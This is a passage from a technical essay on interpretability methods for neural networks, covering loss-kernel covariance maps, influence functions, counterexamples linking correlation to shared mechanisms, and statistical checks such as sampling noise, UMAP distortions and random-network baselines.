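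The experiment went less well in a language model. Kreer and colleagues took Pythia-14M, an already trained model with 14 million weights, and trained it further (fine-tuned it) on 100 random halves of a set of Wikipedia texts. EK-FAC scored 0.221, gradient similarity 0.198 and the covariance 0.110, with standard deviations of 0.11 to 0.13. The covariance's score was the best result of a wide search over the sampler's settings. Kreer and colleagues blame the sampler and expect better ones to close the gap. This is plausible given the trouble that Ji and colleagues had with Pythia-1B, but it has not yet been shown. For models of up to 2.8 billion weights, Kreer and colleagues compared only how much computing the methods needed, because retraining would have needed too much.

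Kreer and colleagues repeated the whole image experiment five times with different random seeds. The scores for the covariance, EK-FAC and gradient similarity varied substantially between seeds, but rose and fell together. They conclude that either the score is an unreliable measure, or influence functions in general fail to capture what a single training example contributes. The second possibility would weaken the training-effect claim, and their data can't rule it out.

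### From an ideal learner to a real one

The identity is exact, so its predictions can fail only because the covariance was estimated inaccurately or because actual training differs from the ideal learner, which it does in several ways.

Real changes to a training set are finite, but the derivative describes an infinitesimal change in importance. Removing a photograph takes its importance from 1 to 0, and the covariance changes along the way. This makes predictions less accurate, especially for groups of photographs. If a training set contains two nearly identical photographs of a terrier, removing either one may have little effect because the other remains, while removing both has a large effect that the sum of the two small predictions misses.

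Gradient descent also produces one setting of the weights rather than a distribution over them. Kreer and colleagues expect the covariance to predict retraining because they hypothesize that training by stochastic gradient methods approximates Bayesian inference. Even if it does, it is unclear which Bayesian learner it approximates. In the CIFAR-10 experiment they set *n*β to 200 for a training set of 47,500 photographs, so the identity was exact for a learner that gives each photograph about 1/240 of its ordinary weight. They chose this value because it worked, and there is no theory yet for what it should be.

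The probe distribution also stays near one trained network, while retraining from scratch can lead to very different weights. Elliott and Murfet saw a similar problem in their magnet simulation. At low temperatures it got stuck with nearly all spins pointing one way, and the measured covariances collapsed. The true covariances are large because the full distribution includes both the up state and the down state. Fine-tuning starts from the trained weights, so a local probe should suit it better than retraining from scratch. The covariance did worst in the Pythia experiment, which used fine-tuning, but the sampler was also at its weakest there, so the result is only weak evidence about how well local probes suit fine-tuning.

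In a small image classifier, a positive covariance is therefore decent evidence that more emphasis on one group of photographs would lower the loss on another. It is weaker evidence about a single pair, because the retraining score tests sums over hundreds or thousands of photographs, where errors in individual entries can cancel. To test the beagle and the terrier alone, a researcher would have to retrain many times with and without the terrier, since chance differences between runs would otherwise hide the effect.

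Correctly predicting the effects of retraining would also not explain how the network works inside. In the slides for ICLR 2026, Kreer and colleagues' list of unresolved questions includes what researchers can learn from the method about a model's internal structure.

### Correlated influence and procedural knowledge

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) took the inference from correlation considerably further in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They asked whether language models answer simple mathematical questions by retrieving answers from their training data or by applying a procedure learned from it.

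They studied two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights. For 40 factual and 40 mathematical questions per model, they used EK-FAC to estimate how much each of 5 million training documents influenced the model's answer. This gave each question a list of 5 million scores, and they correlated these lists for every pair of questions. Two questions have a high correlation if the same documents help or harm the model's answers to both. In terms of the loss kernel, this is like comparing two whole rows of the table instead of reading the one entry for the pair.

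In the smaller model, questions about the slope of a line through two points had an average correlation of 0.32 with each other, while factual questions averaged 0.06. To check that the slope questions weren't correlated merely because of similar wording, Ruis and colleagues wrote control questions that look like them but need no calculation, such as one that states the slope of a line and then asks for it. That control question had an average correlation of 0.05 with the slope questions.

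They also counted how many pairs within each type of question had a higher correlation than any question of that type had with the questions outside it that they used for comparison:

| Type of question | Model | Pairs above the comparison level |
|---|---|---|
| Slopes | 7 billion | 120 of 190 |
| Slopes | 35 billion | 138 of 190 |
| Two-step arithmetic | 7 billion | 84 of 190 |
| Linear equations | 35 billion | 34 of 190 |

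Ruis and colleagues concluded that superficial similarities explain most of the correlation for linear equations. For the other problem types, they inferred that the models learn procedures from documents that demonstrate them, then apply those procedures to new numbers.

The correlation alone would not justify this, but they had other evidence. For each question, they searched the 500 most influential documents for the answer. For the smaller model, they found it for 55% of the factual questions but only 7.4% of the mathematical ones. For the larger model, the figures were 30% and zero. Documents that explain how to calculate a slope, in code or formulas, were among the top 100 for 16 of the 20 slope questions in the smaller model and all 20 in the larger.

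Formatting is harder to rule out as an explanation. Two factual questions, about the chemical symbol for gold and the name for a housefly larva, had a correlation of 0.63, apparently because both answers were short and put a word in quotation marks. Two slope questions with the same answer had a correlation of only 0.55, which Ruis and colleagues attributed to different line breaks. They found the highest correlations where both the procedure and the layout of the answer matched. The control questions don't separate the effects of procedure and layout, because an answer that needs no calculation also lacks the layout of a worked calculation.

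A comparison between the two models also casts some doubt on the inference. Across the 36 questions that both models received, the average correlation between their scores was 0.02. For the slope questions it was 0.03, even though one might expect a document that teaches how to calculate a slope to help both models. Ruis and colleagues interpret the result as showing that larger models rely on very different documents, which fits earlier findings, but error in the estimates could also lower the correlation.

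Ruis and colleagues tested the influence scores by removing training examples, but only in fine-tuning. They fine-tuned a model with 7 billion weights on 8,000 reading-comprehension questions, removed the 2,000 that EK-FAC ranked as most helpful, and fine-tuned it again from the same starting point. Accuracy was 38%, compared with 57% after removing 2,000 at random and 43% after removing the 2,000 that gradient similarity ranked highest. EK-FAC can therefore find examples that affect accuracy in fine-tuning. Repeating the test for pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns from general text, would have taken too much compute. Ruis and colleagues also scored only a sample of the pretraining documents, and acknowledge that the models might retrieve answers from rare documents outside it. They consider this unlikely, partly because they found many of the intermediate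 answers within the sample, where they had little influence.

Other researchers have since changed the training data directly. *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) found that training first on data generated by particular simple algorithms improves particular reasoning skills. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) found that starting with a short phase of such abstract data improves later training on language, code and mathematics. In *Programming by Backprop*, Cook and Sapora (2025) fine-tuned models on written instructions and found that one instruction could replace up to 100 worked examples. However, the models followed these instructions less reliably than instructions in the prompt.

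These experiments make Ruis and colleagues' conclusion more credible because they show that models can learn reusable procedures from data that describes or demonstrates them. They don't show that Cohere's models learned to calculate slopes from the top-ranked documents. To test that, someone would have to remove those documents from the pretraining data and retrain the models.

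## Why shared sensitivity does not identify a shared mechanism

The losses on two photographs can be strongly correlated without depending on any of the same weights, or uncorrelated while depending on exactly the same ones. Adam and colleagues do prove one link between covariance and mechanisms. If a network handles two tasks with entirely separate weights, the covariance between a loss from one task and a loss from the other is zero. Their experiment with addition and division was based on this prediction. What we can infer from a nonzero covariance depends on the assumptions of the proof.

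### The proposition about separate mechanisms

The proposition makes four assumptions:

- The weights divide into two sets, *w*_A and *w*_B, with no weight in both.
- The training examples divide into two tasks, A and B, with none left over.
- The loss on every example of task A depends only on *w*_A, and the loss on every example of task B depends only on *w*_B.
- The weights follow the probe distribution, with its exponential penalty on the total training loss and a Gaussian of equal width in every direction.

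The first three assumptions make the total loss a sum, *L*(*w*) = *L*_A(*w*_A) + *L*_B(*w*_B). The exponential of a sum is a product, so the first factor of the probe distribution splits into exp(−β*L*_A) × exp(−β*L*_B). The Gaussian splits as well, because the squared distance from the trained weights is a sum over individual weights. Together these give

*p*(*w*) = *p*_A(*w*_A) × *p*_B(*w*_B),

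which means that *w*_A and *w*_B are independent. For independent quantities, the expected value of a product is the product of the expected values. If *z* is an example of task A and *z*′ is an example of task B, then

Cov[ℓ(*z*), ℓ(*z*′)] = E[ℓ(*z*)] E[ℓ(*z*′)] − E[ℓ(*z*)] E[ℓ(*z*′)] = 0.

So if the covariance is not zero, at least one of the assumptions is false, but the covariance doesn't show which one. The two inputs might share weights, some other training examples might depend on weights from both sets, or the sampler might never have reached the probe distribution.

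The assumptions are false for photographs in Inception because the first layer applies the same weights to every photograph. A nonzero covariance between the beagle and the terrier therefore rules out a hypothesis already known to be false. The converse of the proposition would be more useful, but it is false, so a researcher cannot infer separate mechanisms from zero covariance.

### Correlation without a shared weight

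Counterexamples are easiest to construct when the disturbances are small. The loss on an input then changes by approximately its gradient times the change in the weights, and the covariance of two losses is

Cov ≈ *g*_Aᵀ Σ *g*_B,

where *g*_A and *g*_B are the two gradients and Σ is the covariance matrix of the weights under the probe distribution. Σ is approximately the inverse of the precision matrix, which adds the curvature of the training loss (times β) to the strength of the spring, γ.

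Suppose a network has only two weights, *w*₁ and *w*₂, both zero at the end of training. The beagle and terrier photographs are held out from training, like those on the ImageNet map. The beagle's loss depends only on *w*₁ and the terrier's only on *w*₂, with *g*_A = (1, 0) and *g*_B = (0, 1). Other photographs, which are in the training set, add (*w*₁ − *w*₂)²/2 to the training loss, penalizing any difference between the two weights.

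With β = 1 and γ = 1, the precision matrix has rows (2, −1) and (−1, 2). Its inverse, Σ, has rows (2/3, 1/3) and (1/3, 2/3). The two losses each have a variance of 2/3 and their covariance is 1/3, so their correlation is 0.5, even though the two photographs share no weights. If the other photographs penalise a mismatch nine times as strongly, the correlation rises to 0.9.

Changing *w*₁ by hand while holding *w*₂ fixed would change the loss on the beagle but not on the terrier, so the shared-component claim is false here. The training-effect claim is true, because giving the beagle more importance in training would move *w*₁, and the other photographs would cause *w*₂ to move with it.

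The other photographs connect the two weights much as region A connected regions B and C in Elliott and Murfet's magnet. Very little correlation passed through region A, but in a network the amount depends on how strongly the rest of the training data couples the weights.

### Shared weights without correlation

Conversely, two losses can have zero covariance even though they depend on the same weights, because the weights' contributions can cancel, like those of the two components at the start of this article. If the beagle's loss depends on *w*₁ + *w*₂, the terrier's depends on *w*₁ − *w*₂, and Σ is the identity matrix, the covariance is zero, but changing either weight by hand would change both losses.

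The beagle and the terrier have separate mechanisms if we describe the network by *u* = *w*₁ + *w*₂ and *v* = *w*₁ − *w*₂ instead of by individual weights, because the beagle then depends only on *u* and the terrier only on *v*. One could therefore argue that individual weights are the wrong coordinates, and Adam and colleagues accept that mechanisms may be separable only after a change of coordinates like this. But a zero in the table of covariances doesn't show which coordinates to use, and the neurons and attention heads that researchers switch off are defined in the original ones.

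Other zeros remain in any coordinates. Suppose there is a single weight *w*, distributed symmetrically around zero, and that disturbing it changes the beagle's loss by *w* and the terrier's by *w*². Then

Cov(*w*, *w*²) = E[*w*³] − E[*w*] E[*w*²] = 0.

Both losses depend on the same weight, and the change in the beagle's loss exactly determines the change in the terrier's. Covariance does not capture this relationship because it only measures linear association.

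The zero covariance also depends on the rest of the training data. Elliott and Murfet work out the same case for a training loss of λ*w*²/2 + α*w*³/6 plus a fourth-order term, where a nonzero α makes the loss steeper on one side of its minimum. The covariance is then approximately −2α/(λ³*t*²), with *t* = *n*β. Its sign depends on which side is steeper, even if the two photographs use the weight in the same way as before.

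Even when shared weights do produce a correlation, its size is a poor guide to how much the two inputs rely on them. In coordinates where the weights vary independently, the covariance is a sum over directions,

Cov ≈ Σᵢ *a*ᵢ*b*ᵢ/λᵢ,

where *a*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ are the slopes of the two losses in direction *i*, and λᵢ is the precision in that direction. Elliott and Murfet point out that the flattest directions dominate, because the weights move furthest there.

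For example, suppose the losses on both photographs have a slope of 3 in a steep direction with λ = 100, and slopes of 1 and −1 in a flat direction with λ = 1. The steep direction contributes 0.09 to the covariance and the flat one contributes −1. The correlation is therefore −0.83, even though each loss is three times as sensitive to the steep direction, where the two agree. A mechanism that much of the training set depends on will tend to lie in steep directions, because disturbing it raises many losses at once. The most widely shared mechanisms may therefore contribute the least to the map.

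### Perfectly fitted inputs

The linear formula gives zero for an input whose loss is already at its minimum, because the gradient there is zero. The covariance then comes from curvature. If both inputs are at their minimum, with Hessians *H*_A and *H*_B, the leading term is

Cov ≈ ½ tr(*H*_A Σ *H*_B Σ),

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. This follows from the next term of Elliott and Murfet's expansion. It can't be negative, because a loss at its minimum can't curve downwards in any direction.

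If the two photographs that share no weight are perfectly fitted, with losses of *w*₁²/2 and *w*₂²/2, their covariance is 1/18 and each variance is 2/9, so their correlation is 0.25. If the other training photographs penalised (*w*₁ + *w*₂)²/2 instead, they would push the weights in opposite directions. The correlation would then be −0.5 in the linear version but still 0.25 in the perfectly fitted version.

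For well-fitted inputs, then, a positive correlation only reflects that large disturbances to the weights in related directions tend to make both answers worse. Neither answer can improve, so the correlation doesn't mean that the same weight changes would improve both. In practice, the loss used for classifiers never quite reaches zero, so the covariance mixes this effect with the linear term. The arithmetic network had reached perfect accuracy on its training examples, so this effect may account for some of the large positive covariances within each task.

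### A hard limit on the loss

The proposition fails without its fourth assumption, which replaces a sharp limit on the training loss with an exponential penalty. This penalty allows the distribution to split into two independent factors.

Suppose that two mechanisms have one weight each, with losses *w*₁² and *w*₂², and that the experimenter draws the weights uniformly from the disc *w*₁² + *w*₂² < ε. When one loss is close to ε, the other must be small. This makes the losses negatively correlated, with a coefficient of −1/3 for any ε, even though the mechanisms are separate.

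With ten weights in each mechanism, the correlation is −0.83, because most of the volume of a high-dimensional ball is near its surface, where the allowance is almost used up. The correlation is much weaker when many mechanisms share one allowance. For a hundred mechanisms with one weight each, it is about −0.01 between any two.

Adam and colleagues justify the replacement by proving that averages under the exponential penalty for all values of β contain the same information as integrals over the low-loss sets for all values of ε. But a map uses only one value of β, and at a single setting the two versions can lead to different conclusions about whether two tasks are related. If an experimenter sampled with the exponential penalty and then discarded every draw whose training loss was too high, the negative correlations would return.

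### From a shared component to a shared algorithm

Suppose a researcher has ruled out all of this, and the correlation between the beagle and the terrier comes from a component that both depend on. Every other photograph may depend on it too. Let the loss on each photograph change by *s* + *e*, where *s* comes from the common component and *e* is independent noise specific to that photograph. If *s* has three times the variance of *e*, every pair of photographs has a correlation of 0.75, including a beagle and a teapot. The two dogs do share a component, but that doesn't explain why they are together on the map.

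An equal rise in every correlation would not change a map of nearest neighbours, but some photographs will be more sensitive to the common component than others. If *s* and *e* have equal variance, two photographs that respond to *s* with a factor of 2 have a correlation of 0.8, while two that respond with a factor of 0.5 have a correlation of 0.2. The first two would look closely related only because both are highly sensitive to *s*. Elliott and Murfet subtract the average loss from each input's loss before computing covariances. This removes a shift that affects all inputs equally, but it does not remove these differences in sensitivity.

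A more specific component can still take part in different algorithms. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that makes the word "John" more likely both in a prompt about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and in an unrelated prompt about the author of the fourth Gospel. Perturbing the neuron's outgoing weights could easily make the losses on the two prompts rise and fall together. Yet the model may recognise the software and the Gospel by quite different steps before the neuron activates.

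A network may not have a single algorithm to find. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to search its possible explanations almost exhaustively.

They first found 85 circuits, meaning subsets of the neurons and connections that still compute XOR with everything else removed. They then tried to interpret each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, whose values fit the neuron's activations. On average, a circuit had 535.8 consistent interpretations, for a total of 45,543.

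Méloux and colleagues also searched in the other direction, starting with two candidate algorithms for XOR and looking for groups of neurons that could represent each algorithm's intermediate steps. To pass, an algorithm had to predict the network's output correctly whenever they changed an intermediate step and made the corresponding change to the neurons. Both algorithms passed perfectly, and there were 159 ways to place them in the network. These 159 explanations are more troubling than the larger number found in the first search, because they passed a test based on interventions, while the logic gates in the first search only had to fit the activations.

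The problem got worse in larger networks:

| | Two neurons per hidden layer | Five neurons per hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| Median number of interpreted circuits | 38 | 910,000 |
| Median number of placements for an algorithm | 8 | 3,700 |

No network had exactly one interpreted circuit, and fewer than 2% had exactly one placement. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four gates, perhaps because this left less spare capacity. Networks with many tasks may therefore be less ambiguous. But when Méloux and colleagues trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, they found 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers alone. They doubt that choosing the simplest explanation would help, since simplicity did not single one out in their experiments.

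They also ask whether an explanation needs to be unique. A researcher who only wants to predict and control a network can use any explanation that lets them do so. This answer is harder to accept for the shared-algorithm claim, which says that the network takes the *same* steps for two inputs. If several incompatible algorithms fit the network equally well for each photograph, a researcher can choose descriptions that match or descriptions that differ. The shared-component claim is less affected by this problem, because switching off a particular neuron either changes both losses or doesn't, regardless of which algorithm is used to describe the network. Interventions on components have their own difficulties, however.

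### Single-purpose neurons and separate weights

Adam and colleagues concede that it may be unrealistic to expect a network to keep distinct mechanisms in separate weights. They cite polysemanticity, the tendency of single neurons to respond to several unrelated things. In late 2026, several researchers argued that this tendency is much weaker than the field had believed.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata (2026) estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, if one counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. Another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis and warns that the numbers depend on how one treats weak activations and what one counts as a single job.

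The essay also reinterprets an Inception circuit that Cammarata helped discover, in which a car signal spreads over neurons that mostly detect dogs. The original interpretation was that the network stored the car signal there for later neurons to recover. Cammarata now thinks that interpretation was wrong, because no later neuron reads that combination of neurons. If so, it is less certain that the network's answer for a car photograph depends on those dog neurons, and someone would have to switch them off to find out.

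Other work supports this. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of the cases they sampled from language models. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that a model's computation can be described as sparsely with neurons as with sparse autoencoder features. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, found that most neurons in another Qwen model have a single role or one that greatly outweighs the rest, but these researchers consider some neurons genuinely polysemantic.

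If these findings hold up, networks come somewhat closer to meeting the proposition's assumptions. A neuron that outputs zero for an input has no effect on the answer, so small changes to its outgoing weights don't affect that input's loss. With more specialised neurons, two unrelated inputs should share fewer sensitive weights.

But a neuron with one job can serve many inputs, as the "John" neuron does, and each input needs many neurons. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons a model must keep active on each token (a word or part of a word) to limit the rise in its loss to 2.9%. The smallest Gemma 3 model needed about 14,000, or 37.9% of its neurons, and the largest needed about 286,000, or 21.5%. If each token's neurons in the largest model were chosen independently at random, two tokens would still share about 61,000. Related tokens probably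 share more. Shone and Dunlap likewise found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons.

A language model also has many weights outside its neurons, such as those in its attention heads and the table that converts tokens into vectors. The neurons and these other components are connected through the residual stream, a running vector that each layer reads from and adds to. Shone and Dunlap explain in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) that each neuron adds a fixed vector, multiplied by its activation, to this stream. Linsefors argues in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (2026) that models compress many features into overlapping directions of the residual stream, though she doesn't expect them to do this in the neurons. If she is right, even single-purpose neurons would read from and write to directions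 that unrelated features partly share.

Two inputs could have correlated losses even if they used entirely different neurons, attention heads and directions. The proposition requires the whole training set to divide into two tasks. One group of training examples that depends on both sets of weights is enough to correlate those weights, as the photographs that penalised (*w*₁ − *w*₂)² did.

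## Errors that make a similarity map look meaningful

A similarity map can show convincing clusters even when some of its correlations come from noise, the colours of the photographs or the settings of the sampler. Researchers can check for most of these errors without changing any of the network's components, and it makes sense to do so before asking what causes a correlation.

### Sampling noise

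A kernel for 10,000 photographs contains 10,000 × 9,999 / 2 = 49,995,000 pairs. Suppose that the 10,000 losses are independent, and that an experimenter estimates their correlations from 100 independent settings of the weights. Each estimate has a standard error of about 1/√100 = 0.1. A normally distributed estimate lands more than 5.5 standard errors above zero about once in fifty million times, so the largest estimate would be about 0.5 even though every true correlation is zero.

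Lists of neighbours look convincing for the same reason. If a photograph's neighbours are the 30 others most correlated with it, nearly all of them in this example have correlations above 0.27. The usual remedy, a Bonferroni correction, divides the acceptable error rate by the number of comparisons. To keep the chance of even one false positive at 5%, the experimenter would have to ignore every correlation below about 0.55.

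Adam and colleagues used 7,500 draws for their ImageNet map. If these were independent, the strongest correlation in pure noise would be only about 0.06. But each draw is one small step away from the last. At their step size of 0.00005 and γ of 4,000, the spring removes a tenth of a weight's displacement per step, so where the training loss is nearly flat, 90% of the displacement carries over to the next draw. For two independent series that carry over a fraction ρ in this way, *N* draws are worth about

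*N*(1 − ρ²)/(1 + ρ²)

independent ones. That reduces 7,500 draws to about 790 and raises the strongest noise correlation to about 0.2.

These figures also assume that the losses have no extreme values. If two losses both jump by ten standard deviations at one of 100 settings and are unrelated at the other 99, their correlation is about 0.5.

Noise is no more likely to pair two dogs than a dog and a teapot, so it can't explain why the map agrees with WordNet across thousands of photographs. Noise is a bigger problem for someone who browses the map and picks out a striking pair.

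One check is to divide the chains into two groups, compute a kernel from each, and see whether the same pairs have high correlations in both. Each chain should stay whole, because alternate draws from one chain are nearly the same weights and would agree even if the chain were unrepresentative. Adam and colleagues instead measured convergence by comparing the kernel after a given number of steps with the final kernel, using centered kernel alignment (CKA), which scores the similarity of two kernels from 0 to 1. This is a weaker check because the final kernel includes the earlier draws, and the score has to reach 1 by the end however noisy the final kernel is.

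Split chains start from the same weights and use the same settings, so they can agree and still share an error. Repeating the run with a smaller step size would catch some of these errors. Retraining the network from a new random start instead tests whether the pattern is specific to this network or appears whenever someone trains a similar one.

### Sampler settings

Adam and colleagues tested how the ImageNet kernel depends on γ, the spring strength. They grouped photographs by average colour and computed lift for colour as they had for WordNet. As γ increased, colour lift fell and WordNet lift rose sharply. At γ = 100, blue photographs had especially low correlations with orange ones, while at γ = 1,300 the colour patterns were much fainter. They report that the kernel stabilises between γ = 900 and γ = 1,500.

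Part of this change may be sampling noise. The experiment used 6,000 draws with a step size of 0.0001. At that step size and γ = 100, the spring removes only half a percent of a weight's displacement per step, so in flat directions the 6,000 draws give about as much information as 30 independent ones. This fits the paper's finding that the kernel converges faster at higher γ. Noise weakens every kind of grouping, so it could explain some of the low WordNet lift at γ = 100, but not the high colour lift.

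The stability at high γ is less reassuring than it seems, because any two kernels near the same limit will agree. As γ increases, the spring gets stronger, the training loss has less effect on the draws, and the correlations approach those of gradient similarity, which don't depend on γ. The main map uses γ = 4,000, where the training loss outweighs the spring only in directions where the average loss has a curvature above 200.

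If researchers choose γ because the resulting map agrees with WordNet, they can't cite that agreement as evidence for the method. A safer approach would be to choose the settings without using the labels, for example by how well split chains agree and how far the training loss rises, and then report the map across a range of settings.

Noise in the last layer links photographs that have the same label, and the settings also affect how strong those links are. Adam and colleagues kept this effect off the ImageNet map by deleting same-label links. Ten sampler steps were enough to produce the effect in an untrained network.

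### From the table to the picture

A flat map can't show fifty million correlations accurately. A hundred photographs with no correlation between any two of them are all at distance 1 from each other, but at most three points on a plane can be the same distance apart. The distance 1 − *R* can also break the rule that two points are no farther apart than the sum of their distances to a third. For example, the terrier could have a correlation of 0.7 with both a beagle and a photograph of a carpet, while those two have no correlation with each other. The terrier is then at distance 0.3 from each, so an ordinary map with those distances can place the beagle and the carpet at most 0.6 apart, although their distance is 1.

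UMAP is designed to preserve only each point's nearest neighbours. *Cluster and then Embed* (2025) warns that the positions and sizes of clusters on such maps may not match those in the original data. The position of fruit and vegetables between animals and things on the ImageNet map is therefore weak evidence that the network treats them as intermediate.

Even a point's neighbours on a similarity map aren't always reliable. In tests on two standard collections of small images, *EmbedOR* (2025) found that UMAP placed some points far apart that were close in the original data. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (2025) describes Chari and Pachter's finding that, in single-cell genomics, UMAP and the related program t-SNE often misrepresent both neighbourhoods and clusters. UMAP also makes random choices, and *Why Can't I See My Clusters?* (2025) shows that runs with identical settings can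 contain different artefacts.

*Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues, 2025) defends similarity maps against critics who want scientists to stop using them altogether. The 21 researchers, one of whom created UMAP, argue that the maps are useful for noticing things nobody thought to look for, such as mislabelled or duplicated samples, provided that someone tests the resulting hypotheses separately. They also point out that sorting data into clusters can distort it even more than drawing it on a plane.

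The simplest check is to go back to the table. Adam and colleagues did this for their main result by computing lift from the correlations themselves. *Towards Spectroscopy*, which studies susceptibilities in the language model Pythia-14M, goes further and calls its UMAP pictures "purely illustrative". Its clusters come from a graph that links each piece of text to its nearest neighbours in the full space, which has one dimension for each attention head. Starting from a random piece of text, an algorithm ranks the others by how closely the graph connects them to it. It then looks for the cut-off that gives the cluster with the lowest conductance, which is roughly the share of its members' links that lead outside it. The algorithm removes that cluster and starts again. This produced 510 clusters.

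Random sets of texts have a conductance of about 1, but this is too easy a comparison for clusters that an algorithm selected for low conductance. A fairer comparison would be with clusters that the same search finds in shuffled data. The study has better evidence from larger models. It remeasured the conductance of the same 510 clusters using susceptibilities from models with 31 million to 1.4 billion weights. The values stayed well below 1, although nobody had selected the clusters to fit those models.

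### Labels, pixels and difficulty

A similarity map can accurately show a real correlation whose explanation has little to do with how the network recognises dogs.

Deleting same-label links doesn't remove every effect of the labels. Suppose that a disturbance only adds independent noise δₖ to the network's score for each label *k*. The loss on a photograph then changes by approximately

Σₖ (*p*ₖ − *y*ₖ) δₖ,

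where *p*ₖ is the probability that the network gives to label *k*, and *y*ₖ is 1 for the correct label and 0 for the rest. If the network gives the beagle photograph 60% for "beagle" and 40% for "foxhound", and the terrier photograph 60% for "terrier" and 40% for "foxhound", the two losses have a correlation of 0.5. It comes entirely from the wrong answer they share. A network is likelier to confuse a dog with another dog than with a teapot, so this effect could produce some of the agreement with WordNet, whatever steps led the network to its answers. To check, an experimenter could hold the last layer fixed and disturb only the others. Adam and colleagues note that methods based on gradients or activations often leave the last layer out for a similar reason.

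Photographs of dogs may also resemble each other in ways that any network would pick up. In *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022) compared the first layers of image classifiers. For each network, they made a table of how similar its activations were for every pair of photographs, then scored the match between two networks' tables with CKA. Two networks whose weights they had scrambled with heavy noise scored 0.99, higher than the 0.95 for a trained network and a version of it fine-tuned on other photographs. The scrambled networks matched because both largely preserved the similarities between the raw images. Cui and colleagues then subtracted the part of each network's table that pixel similarities could predict and compared what was left. The scrambled pair now scored 0.43 and the trained pair 0.72.

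The same subtraction would work on a loss kernel, where we could remove pixel similarity and test whether the WordNet lift remains. This control is limited because two photographs of the same dog in different positions can have very different pixels. Cui and colleagues also found that the correction helped mainly in the early layers.

Comparing the map with one from a very different architecture can help show whether it is specific to the network. If the two maps are nearly the same, the correlations may still be real in both networks, but they probably reflect the photographs and labels more than anything specific to one network's internal organisation. They would then be a poor guide to which components to examine.

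Difficulty is a third possible confounder. A disturbance that makes the network slightly worse at everything will mostly affect photographs it was already unsure about, and their losses will rise together. Dogs could form a cluster partly because ImageNet has many breeds that are hard to tell apart. To test this, an experimenter could replace each photograph's neighbours with random photographs that have the same loss and loss variance. If the replacements share the photograph's WordNet branch nearly as often as the neighbours did, difficulty explains most of the lift.

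### Random networks

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found parts of its brain whose signal appeared to predict the emotions in the pictures. They had deliberately not corrected for multiple comparisons. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses "dead salmon" for any analysis that finds an explanation in a system known to contain no relevant mechanism.

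Its first example is a version of the language model BERT with random weights, in which some activation patterns correlated with whether a film review was positive, at the usual 5% level. A standard correction would remove these correlations, but other results were harder to dismiss. For each layer of the trained BERT, the researchers fitted a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict a review's sentiment from the activations. The probes did much better than guessing at every layer. But when the researchers repeated the test on 100 randomised copies of BERT, the trained network's results were not statistically distinguishable from the copies' at any layer. The words of a review already carry information about its sentiment, and random layers preserve some of it.

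The comparison gives a *p*-value of

*p* = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (*B* + 1),

where *B* is the number of random networks. With 20 of them, the smallest possible value is 1/21, or about 0.048. For a loss kernel, the score could be WordNet lift.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of matching mean and variance. A language model described each autoencoder feature from examples of text that activated it, then used the description to judge which words in other examples activated it. The descriptions often worked about as well for the random networks as for the trained ones, especially in the larger models. When the researchers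 instead fed a trained model fresh noise in place of each word, the descriptions' accuracy fell to about chance.

The features of trained networks may still be meaningful. In the random networks, a feature tended to respond to one word or a few, whereas features in the later layers of trained networks responded to a wider range. The usual score missed this difference. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026) instead fixed parts of the autoencoders at random values. These autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. On a test of editing the model's behaviour, they scored 0.73 and the fully trained ones scored 0.72, so even a measure based on interventions didn't distinguish the two.

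The loss kernel does better on this test, since its map had almost no structure before training. But Adam and colleagues had removed the links between inputs with the same label. If they had kept those links, the untrained network would have shown clusters for every label. They also judged the result by looking at the map. A lift score would make the comparison more exact.

An untrained network is also a rather weak baseline. It gives every label about the same probability, so two photographs can't share a particular wrong answer, and it would not show the effect of the beagle and terrier both resembling foxhounds. Heap and colleagues found that networks with weights randomised but kept at their trained size resembled trained networks more closely than networks at initialisation did. Someone testing the loss kernel could also use these networks and partly trained ones as baselines.

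### Simple features crowd out complex ones

A map can pass all these checks and still leave out much of what the network computes. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained small networks to report two features of a string of 32 zeros and ones. The easy feature was the value of one particular digit, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other digits was odd. The networks learned both perfectly and had a separate output for each, so the two features mattered equally to the task.

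Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) report in *Representation biases* that the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance in activations in the layer just before the outputs, while the hard feature explained about 5%. If the remaining variance is unrelated noise, the average activation similarity is 0.55 for two inputs that match on both features, 0.45 for two that match only on the easy one, and −0.45 for two that match only on the hard one. A map of these similarities would show two clusters, one for each value of the easy feature, and little sign that the network computes anything else. The researchers saw the same two clusters when they plotted the activations along the two directions of greatest variance.

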